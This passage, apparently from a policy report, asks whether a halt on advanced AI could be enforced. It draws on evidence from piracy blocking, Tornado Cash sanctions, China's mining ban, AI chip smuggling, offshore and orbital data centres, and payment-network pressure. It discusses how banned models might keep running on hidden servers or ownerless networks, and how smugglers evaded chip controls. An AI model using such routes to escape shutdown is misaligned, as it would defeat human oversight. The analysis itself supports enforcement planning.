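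British courts instead ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. Danaher, Smith and a third economist, Rahul Telang, studied three rounds of blocks. In 2012 providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, and its users moved to other pirate sites or found ways round the block. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 worked better. The 2014 blocks cut total piracy among affected users by about 22%, and those users' visits to legal subscription sites rose by between 7% and 12%. The film industry helps fund the economists' research centre, so their results call for some caution, though they also reported that the 2012 block failed.

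None of these blocks removed a single film from BitTorrent. They made films more tedious to find, and some people gave up.

Cheap legal streaming gave those people an alternative. The economists Aguiar and Waldfogel found that Spotify's growth displaced piracy as well as paid downloads. But piracy can return when legal services get worse or more expensive. MUSO, which sells anti-piracy services, counted 130 billion visits to pirate websites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024, while films and series spread across more subscriptions.

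Most film and television pirates no longer use ownerless networks. MUSO found that unlicensed streaming accounted for 96% of this piracy in 2023. Authorities often close streaming sites, which have operators, but watching a film on one is easier than downloading it through BitTorrent. Most users apparently care more about that convenience than about whether the service may disappear.

### A program that nobody could change

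Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what that person receives and spends there. Tornado Cash hides the link between payments. A user puts a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which of them made a given withdrawal.

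The pools are programs stored on the blockchain. *Van Loon v. TREA*, an American appeals court opinion (Willett, 2024), describes how the developers could update them at first but gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to change or remove the pools. Holders of a Tornado Cash token can vote on optional features, but not on the pools. In May 2023 an attacker took complete control of that voting system and still had no power over the pools.

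The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022, saying that people, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with the service, but mostly not for foreigners, so some use would have continued even if everyone had obeyed.

### How far use fell

Four economists measured the effect on Ethereum up to December 2023. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, compared average weekly use before and after the sanctions:

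| Weekly average | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

Weak cryptocurrency markets in 2022 may explain part of the decline, but the sudden drop in the week of the announcement points to the sanctions.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a steeper fall, of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. Their starting figure for Ethereum looks too high. They give an average of over 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, or around 500,000 in total, yet they count only about 202,000 deposits up to June 2025. They may have averaged a busy period. Even so, they show that use also collapsed on two blockchains with weaker ties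 to the US, and suggest that shared wallet software spread the restrictions to them.

The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool gives better privacy. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller Ethereum pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, and only the 100-ether pool held less. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held over 200,000 ether, lost more than two-thirds of it within 18 months, and kept shrinking. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether was still there in June 2025, so Brownworth and colleagues are more believable on this point. Tornado Cash still worked, but the people using it had far fewer new users to hide among.

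It is unclear whether the sanctions drove away money launderers. Some users had innocent reasons for wanting privacy. One of the people who sued the Treasury had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Law-abiding users like him had the most reason to stop, while North Korean hackers were already under sanctions. But large deposits, which a thief with millions to launder needs to make, also fell sharply, by about 16,300 ether a week in the 100-ether pool.

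The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to a court in Texas. Cristodaro and colleagues found no substantial rebound in the following three months. That is a short period, and after more than two and a half years of sanctions, former users may have found another method or lost the habit. The researchers couldn't see where those users went, so they don't know how much laundering moved elsewhere.

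### Who obeyed

The Treasury couldn't switch off the pools, but most people reached them through companies that it could punish. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. Some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions involving the sanctioned addresses, and major wallets disabled access or showed warnings. Companies that relay users' requests to the blockchain refused to pass on any meant for the pools. Skilled users could get around all of this by running their own software, but ordinary users would probably have given up.

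Compliance was weaker once a request reached Ethereum. Specialist firms called builders gather transactions into blocks, and services called relays pass the blocks to proposers, who choose which one to add to the blockchain. Some relays promised to filter out sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that these relays caught most of them, but that every relay let some through. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the block-building system, found that none of the compliant relays adapted promptly when the Treasury updated its sanctions list in November 2022, and concluded that filtering delayed sanctioned transactions but did not keep them off the blockchain.

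Builders changed their behaviour when the law became clearer. For the first year, several large ones kept including Tornado Cash transactions while six of its users challenged the sanctions in court. On August 17, 2023 a district court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the 12 big builders in the study went through one firm, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks.

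Brownworth and colleagues see this dependence on one builder as a sign of fragility, but a service like this needs very few willing builders to keep running. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if builders include a transaction in only a tenth of blocks, it waits about two minutes on average. If they included it in only one block in a thousand, the average wait would be a little over three hours, which would be inconvenient but tolerable for someone laundering stolen money.

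The two largest proposers, who together added about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout. They could have avoided them by choosing other builders, as some smaller proposers did. Blocks with these transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees, so money doesn't explain their choice. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) concludes that large participants who value openness on principle were sustaining the network's resistance to censorship. An ownerless AI service might have the same kind of operators, who would keep running it at a loss despite an order to halt.

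### The court ruling and the developers

In November 2024 the appeals court overturned the district court's decision. The law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, held that the unchangeable pools were nobody's property, because nobody could own or control them, and that the Treasury had therefore exceeded its powers. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later, saying it was using its own discretion.

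So giving up control of the pools had protected them from this law as well as from interference. But the ruling doesn't cover the parts of Tornado Cash that people can still change, and Willett invited Congress to update the 1970s law. A ban on running or using a dangerous AI model could apply even if nobody owned the model.

The ruling also did little for the people who had built Tornado Cash. Dutch authorities arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and left prison with an electronic tag in February 2025 to prepare his case. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It couldn't agree on two other charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to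 evade sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on both. The US also charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, and kept him under sanctions when it delisted the software (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, 2025).

Imprisoning a developer doesn't affect a finished program that no one can change, but it may discourage people from writing the next one, or at least from doing so under their own names. This could matter more for AI than for Tornado Cash, whose pools have worked without updates since 2020, because an AI service without new models would soon fall behind its competitors.

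### When the participants changed the record

Ethereum's users have stopped a program once. In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million of ether into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the blockchain. On June 17 someone exploited a flaw in the program and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into an account they controlled. The program's rules kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond.

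Under the first plan, miners, who added the blocks at the time, would refuse any transaction that touched the stolen money. Researchers found that attackers could exploit this by sending miners heavy calculations, which the miners would have to run without pay before refusing. The developers dropped the plan and wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most miners adopted the new version on July 20, and the rescue succeeded.

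Hu and Fangting cite this case to show how hard such programs are to stop, since halting just one required a disputed change to the entire network. The case also shows that an ownerless network can be halted if enough of its participants agree. Participants were unusually motivated in 2016 because The DAO held about 14% of all ether and many of them had invested in it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favoured the change, though the votes cast represented only about one-twentieth of all ether.

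A minority continued to run the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the money. The coins there were worth far less, so the rescue still achieved most of its purpose. But a similar split over a dangerous AI system would leave the system running on the minority's machines.

The community has been less willing to intervene since. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of code that other people's wallets relied on, locking up about 514,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but a majority voted against it the next year, and the money is still stuck. Nobody made a serious attempt to remove Tornado Cash this way either, even though proposers and the other computers that check blocks could have rejected any block that included its transactions.

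### Whether costly AI could survive in the same way

Published weights would be at least as hard to erase as a pirated film. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to download on an ordinary 100-megabit connection, and a file-sharing network could distribute it without a central server.

Running a large model on an ownerless network is much harder than keeping a record of payments, because it takes far more computing. When Brownworth and colleagues studied Ethereum, about 7,500 computers each repeated its calculations. If each of them had to run a leading open-weight model on a $300,000 server, they would need more than $2 billion of equipment to do the work of one server. An ownerless AI service would instead have to send each request to one or a few machines, and authorities could look for those machines.

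Shrinking such a service could also stop it, which wasn't true of Tornado Cash. The pools cost nothing to maintain when nobody is using them, so they could lose three-quarters of their traffic and still work. An AI server uses a lot of electricity and loses value every month, whether or not anyone is paying for it. If a ban drove away three-quarters of the customers, many owners would switch their machines off or rent them out for something legal. Some might continue on principle, as Ethereum's largest proposers did, but those proposers gave up only a fraction of their fees on some blocks, while these owners would have to cover the cost of a server.

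AI does have one advantage over a mixing service, because a model answers just as well for one person as for a million, while Tornado Cash gives each user less privacy as others leave. A small group with its own servers and enough money could therefore keep using a large model after the public service had collapsed, and anyone with a model small enough to run on a home computer wouldn't need a network at all.

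## Can the computing hardware move out of reach?

Governments should find the hardware behind advanced AI much easier to control than a spammer's servers, which can be cheaply replaced by renting others. Advanced AI runs on scarce, expensive chips and needs a lot of power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, as much electricity as about 80,000 households use. But Bitcoin mining also needs specialised machines and a lot of power, and it survived a ban in the country that mined the most. Smugglers have also moved large numbers of AI chips past American export controls.

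### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that race to solve puzzles, and the winner of each race receives new bitcoins. According to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), China's share of the world's mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the Chinese government banned mining that June.

Miners in China switched off almost at once. Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reports that global mining power declined by 38% in June 2021, a drop roughly equal to China's share by then, and that declared mining in mainland China fell to zero. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), global mining power was lowest on June 27, had almost fully recovered by December 21, and reached a record in February 2022.

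The table shows where the mining went. Its last column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the 2026 figures come from an industry data firm (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026) and the rest come from Cambridge.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (declared) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
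| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Part of the jump in August came from China's machines dropping out of the total, which raised every other country's share. But the US also nearly tripled its mining power between June 2021 and January 2022, from 26 to 71 exahashes per second (EH/s). Bitcoin's design encourages this displacement, because the network issues new coins at about the same rate however many machines compete for them. Every miner who stopped in China therefore left more for miners elsewhere. If one country banned its AI companies, those abroad would gain in much the same way.

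Kazakhstan was a poor refuge for cryptocurrency miners. Within months, power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted mining there, and the government then raised taxes and began cracking down on unregistered miners. By mid-2026 the country was no longer among the ten largest mining countries.

Mining in China also came back, or never fully stopped. After two months at zero, China's reported share jumped to 22% in September 2021. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many had kept running and disguised their location with foreign proxy servers. That explanation doesn't fit well with the 38% fall in June, which suggests that nearly all had stopped. Perhaps many switched off, waited to see how strict the authorities would be, and started again over the summer.

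Five years after the ban, China is still the third-largest Bitcoin mining country. Philpot puts its mining power at about 115 EH/s, nearly as much as the whole world had in June 2021, though machines have improved a lot since then. A Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025) explains that regions such as Xinjiang have more electricity than they can send elsewhere, and that some local governments built too many data centres. China also never banned making or selling mining machines. Canaan, a big manufacturer, got 30.3% of its revenue from China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

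A government can also exempt itself from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its mining power rose by about 20% that spring. A specialist whom Philpot quotes says the state runs most of the country's mining. Governments might likewise exempt their own military AI from a halt.

If an AI halt covered every large country, the machines would have no country like the US to move to. AI training is also harder to hide than mining. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so miners can scatter their machines among sheds and small power stations. The chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, so thousands of them are normally kept in one building. A server that only runs a finished model is much more like a mining machine, and so is easier to hide.

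### How many chips smugglers move

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers typically buy chips through a legitimate-looking company, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) The smuggled chips would make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts computing power that China rents from Western companies, and puts the country's total at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The smuggled share of that total would be about a quarter.

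Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a guess based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. It also adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and their typical sales, gives a similar total.

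Other researchers have reached similar figures, but not independently. CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk based its estimate on that figure, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method. Trade records are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from customs.

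Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Among the deals Epoch AI lists, one dealer sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million. Another sold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a markup of only 28%. These markups include the dealers' profit, so evading the controls costs smugglers less than the full markup. At the manufacturer's price in the second deal, 10,000 chips would cost $375 million, or $750 million if a smuggler charged double. That price would deter most small firms, but probably not a government or a very large company.

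### What the prosecutions show

In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to Fortune (2026), they accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself.

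EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how the scheme allegedly got past inspections. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the inspectors had seen nonworking dummies and the real servers were already in China. Prosecutors also cite a recording made in December, the day before a US government inspection. They say it shows Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, helping to loosen serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and swap them. Sun has since pleaded guilty and agreed to testify if asked.

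Other cases involve similar methods. Prosecutors in Florida say a supposed property company with no completed deals bought chips for China. Prosecutors in Texas say a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who allegedly shipped servers through third countries with false paperwork.

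If the allegations are true, the stickers, dummy machines and shell company used in the deception cost very little compared with a billion dollars of servers. The risk of prison is more serious, but it falls mostly on middlemen whom the US or Taiwan can arrest, and hardly at all on the buyers in China.

Most of the arrests also came too late to stop the chips. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often trace earlier shipments, but by then the machines are probably running in China. Customs officers sometimes intercept a shipment. In June 2026 Malaysia seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), but they were worth only about half a percent of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

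Sometimes it is unclear whether chips are missing at all. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 chips went to China.

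Chinese companies could more simply rent chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until a US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand. Renting should be easier to police than smuggling, because the machines stay in a known building whose owner wants to keep buying chips.

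Smuggling on this scale could undermine a pause in training. Chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s would be enough for several of the largest training runs if one developer had them all. But one dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, so many of the chips are probably scattered among companies that couldn't easily pool them. The smugglers also relied on diverting chips from the legal market. If a halt stopped new sales, they would have only existing chips to trade.

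### Factories and data centres

Secretly making advanced chips would be far harder than smuggling them. The few factories that can make advanced chips depend on a handful of suppliers for special memory and for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, and thinks tracking new chip production would be much easier than tracking chips already sold.

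China has tried hard to build its own industry but still makes few advanced chips. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip company, will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the US. (The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip.) If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's output comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025. China may therefore have got more computing power from smugglers in 2025 than Huawei will produce in 2026.

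Control over the factories wouldn't help with chips already installed. Large data centres still hold most of these, but the number held elsewhere is likely to grow along with total sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country that kept buying 3% of the total would be buying about six times as much computing power after two years. Dozens of governments now want their own data centres, so more of the world's chips will probably end up in places where a halt needs another government's consent.

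Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which chip making is concentrated enough to control is getting shorter. It may last only about as long as it would take to build controls into the chips. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

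### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres where cooling or sunlight is plentiful. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company aimed to power orbiting data centres, according to CyberScoop. Someone might use the same technology to escape the law, though these projects weren't attempts to do so.

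On the high seas a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, so the owner of a floating data centre could register it in a tolerant country. Fuel would be the main difficulty. Generating 100 megawatts with marine diesel engines would burn roughly 450 tonnes a day, so tankers would have to visit regularly. Other governments could ban their companies from supplying the ship, as Britain did with the pirate radio ships. A ship that only ran already trained models could manage with far less fuel. It could also send text answers over a modest satellite link, although that kind of link wasn't good enough for HavenCo's customers.

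An orbiting data centre would also be subject to government control. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and countries must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The US government could therefore order an American company to switch off a satellite registered in the US. A company might try to register its satellite in a more tolerant country, but only a country that launched the satellite, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or launch site could register it. If the company hired a foreign rocket, the government of the rocket's home country would normally have to license the launch as well.

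Putting a data centre in orbit would thus shift control over shutting it down to the country that registered it. If that country refused to join a halt, other states couldn't cut the satellite's power or send inspectors, and destroying it could leave debris that endangered their own satellites. They would at least know where it was, because governments and amateurs routinely track objects in orbit.

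For now, orbit is a poor place to train a large model. A 100-megawatt site would need around a thousand times the power that the International Space Station's original solar panels produced, and huge radiators to shed its heat. Few countries can launch heavy equipment, and broken chips would be hard to replace. Satellites would also need ground stations or customers' terminals to send and receive data, and governments can seize those or withdraw their radio licences. But running a trained model in orbit is much more plausible, because a server with eight AI chips needs only about 10 kilowatts, which a large communications satellite can already supply.

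### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that developers can train one model across distant sites at extra cost, though Kryś and colleagues note that this doesn't reduce the amount of computing needed. A training run that uses 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, while the finished model might fit on one or two. A smuggler's order of 300 chips is only 0.3% of what that training run needs, but it could run well over a dozen copies of the finished model. The 72 servers in the shipment Malaysia stopped could not have trained a leading model, but they could probably have run dozens of copies of one.

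Kryś and colleagues note that serving a model to the public takes much more hardware than running one copy, and that this hardware usually sits in large clusters. A hidden server could answer questions for an office but couldn't replace ChatGPT. Control over hardware could therefore end most use of a banned model, even if some copies kept running.

Those few copies could still matter if the model was good at AI research. Barnett warns that the owner of such a model could make rapid progress on training methods just by running it, and the next training run might then need no more chips than smugglers could supply. Models can also become more capable when they spend longer working on a problem, so a dangerous ability might depend on how much computing power the user has. If the ability required a lot of computing power, the user would need a large cluster, which inspectors would be more likely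 to find.

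## Which kinds of enforcement worked, and how completely?

Most of the markets described so far shrank when governments or companies acted against them, but most survived in some form. The most careful measurements come from two other illegal trades. In one, brand owners and card networks stopped shops that advertised through spam from receiving card payments. In the other, police repeatedly seized websites that sold cyberattacks.

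### Stopping the spammers' card payments

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the shops behind them, and bought goods with specially issued Visa cards. The shops sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

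One sale of Viagra advertised by email involved suppliers in five countries. A Russian company had registered the shop's web address, and the shop ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the order arrived from India ten days later.

Most of these suppliers were easy to replace. One Russian registrar had issued almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but a new address could cost under a dollar, and spammers could choose from about 900 registrars and thousands of hosting companies. Banks were much scarcer. The 76 purchases with payment records went through only 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods. The 95% figure assumes all the shops in one sales programme used the same bank, as nearly all the test purchases suggested. Opening a new account took days or weeks. Over the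 next four months many programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

Brand owners soon tested the idea. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and companies whose products the shops were copying began to make test purchases and complain to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes over two years, placed 429 successful orders and obtained records of about 170 complaints. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to a programme's next sale after it stopped using an account:

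| Next sale | Software, after a complaint | Software, no complaint | Medicines, after a complaint | Medicines, no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 2 (13%) | 18 (41%) | 3 (9%) | 49 (35%) |
| Different bank | 8 (50%) | 18 (41%) | 25 (78%) | 66 (47%) |
| No further sale | 6 (38%) | 8 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 26 (18%) |

Complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks. They seem to have stopped sales only in the software trade, though the numbers are small. Pharmacies that drew complaints were no more likely to stop selling than those that didn't.

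The software campaign was more thorough. One large manufacturer complained about every programme that sold copies of its products, and then about each new account the programmes opened. Banks that specialised in risky customers no longer wanted their business. Several programmes closed in late November 2011, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). Two programmes survived by switching from that manufacturer's products to copies of other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain.

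The pharmacies had more money and faced less consistent pressure. Some began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out test buyers, and a marketer for one of them complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Others disguised what they were selling with false business codes, which appeared on about a tenth of pharmacy payments in 2010 and almost half in the last eight months of the study. These tactics kept the shops open but lost them customers or put their accounts at greater risk.

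They also complicate the measurements. McCoy and colleagues saw only Visa payments, and a shop that refused their order might have recognised a test buyer rather than lost the bank that handled its card payments.

Payment blocking was cheap for the brand owners. A test purchase cost tens of dollars, while a programme that had to change banks could lose more than $1 million that the old bank was holding against refunds. Even in normal times, high-risk sellers could pay 10% or more of each sale in card fees, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. Google (2015) also raised costs in another illegal trade. It studied what criminals needed to register Google accounts in bulk, and made those accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market.

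### Seizing the same websites again and again

A booter is a website that charges $10 to $20 a month to knock other people's websites or home connections offline by flooding them with traffic. Many customers are teenagers who want to beat an opponent in an online game. Two studies measured how police action changed the number of attacks. They used data from decoy servers that attackers tried to exploit and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) covers events up to early 2019, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

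| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
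| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

The figures up to 2018 call for some caution, because Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual falls in attacks and then matched them to events. With enough police announcements, some will coincide with a fall by chance. Collier and colleagues attribute little effect to the two court sentences, since other things were happening around the time of the Mirai case and its apparent effect varied widely between countries. There is better evidence that the December 2018 seizures reduced attacks. Seven booters went offline immediately, including two of the three largest, and the booters' own attack totals fell at the same time as the decoy servers' counts.

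Closing the forum section worked the longest, even though it didn't shut down any booters. It removed the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them. By contrast, when police took down Webstresser, its customers could easily find another service. Attacks on the Netherlands then more than doubled, probably in revenge because Dutch police had led the takedown.

In December 2022 police seized 48 booters, about half of those working. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a very similar web address. Most of their customers didn't follow, and visits to the returned sites stayed 80–90% below the old level. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half the attacks that booters reported, had survived, and small new ones had opened. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures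 may have achieved even less than the table suggests.

The second round was less effective. All 11 booters came back, including nine that police had also seized in December. The typical booter was running again within two hours of registering a new address, compared with eight hours the first time. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round may have driven out only the less committed operators. If so, a failed attempt to halt AI could also leave behind the people best at evading the next attempt.

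Police had more lasting success in discouraging new customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but its effect faded soon after it ended. The agency later set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, partly to make customers distrust the real ones, much as the FBI had done with Anom.

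Losing PayPal also hurt booters. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, also found that losing payment services limited what booters could do.

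### An AI site loses its card payments

Civitai is an American site where people share AI models, mostly for making images, and buy credits to run them. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that people had used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Civitai says payment companies told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose their services.

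Civitai tightened its rules in early May, but its card processor still decided to leave. According to *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (Civitai, 2025), the processor left on May 22, a day early and without warning. Customers could no longer buy credits or memberships by card. Civitai expected to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards again the next month.

Later in May, Civitai banned all content that depicted real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company saying that new payment partners required this before they would continue talks. Card payments did not return to the full site the next month as planned. After looking for nine months for a processor that would accept its adult content, Civitai announced a separate site without adult content, where customers could pay by card. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are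 Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies.

The payment companies took a few months to change what two large sites would host, without a new law or court order. But Civitai stayed online, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Similar pressure could help a recall by making an open-weight model harder for casual users to find.

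Payment companies can also block much more than the harmful material. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how they pressured Itch.io, a shop for independent games, and have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work. A government that relied on them to enforce a halt would have to tell them clearly which models the halt covered, or they might refuse to serve lawful AI companies too.

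### What each method achieved

The table compares these two trades with the earlier markets. "Time taken" is how long the most effective response took to have its main effect, and some entries are rough.

| Market | Price premium | First response | Most effective response | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof hosting | 40–54% at MaxiDed | Complaints, then disconnection | Seizing servers and arresting operators | A year or more of investigation | Smaller hosts, and hosts in tolerant countries |
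| HavenCo | About ten times the usual price | None | None; it had too few customers | Two years until Sealand took over | Nothing |
| Pirate radio | None; listening was free | Prosecuting fort operators | Banning supplies and advertising | Weeks for most stations | Radio Caroline, on and off |
| Offshore poker | Not known | Blocking payments | Charging operators and freezing accounts | Days, but over four years after the payment ban | Smaller offshore sites |
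| Police-proof phones | About €1,400–2,500 for six months; ordinary apps are free | Arresting a seller | Infiltration | Up to about three years per network | Small custom services and ordinary apps |
| File sharing | None; it was free | Suing Napster | Blocking many sites at once, and cheap legal streaming | Years | 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024 |
| Tornado Cash | Not known | Sanctions | Sanctions | Weeks | About a quarter of deposits |
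| Bitcoin mining in China | Not known | National ban | National ban | Weeks | A fifth of world mining within months, 12% in 2026 |
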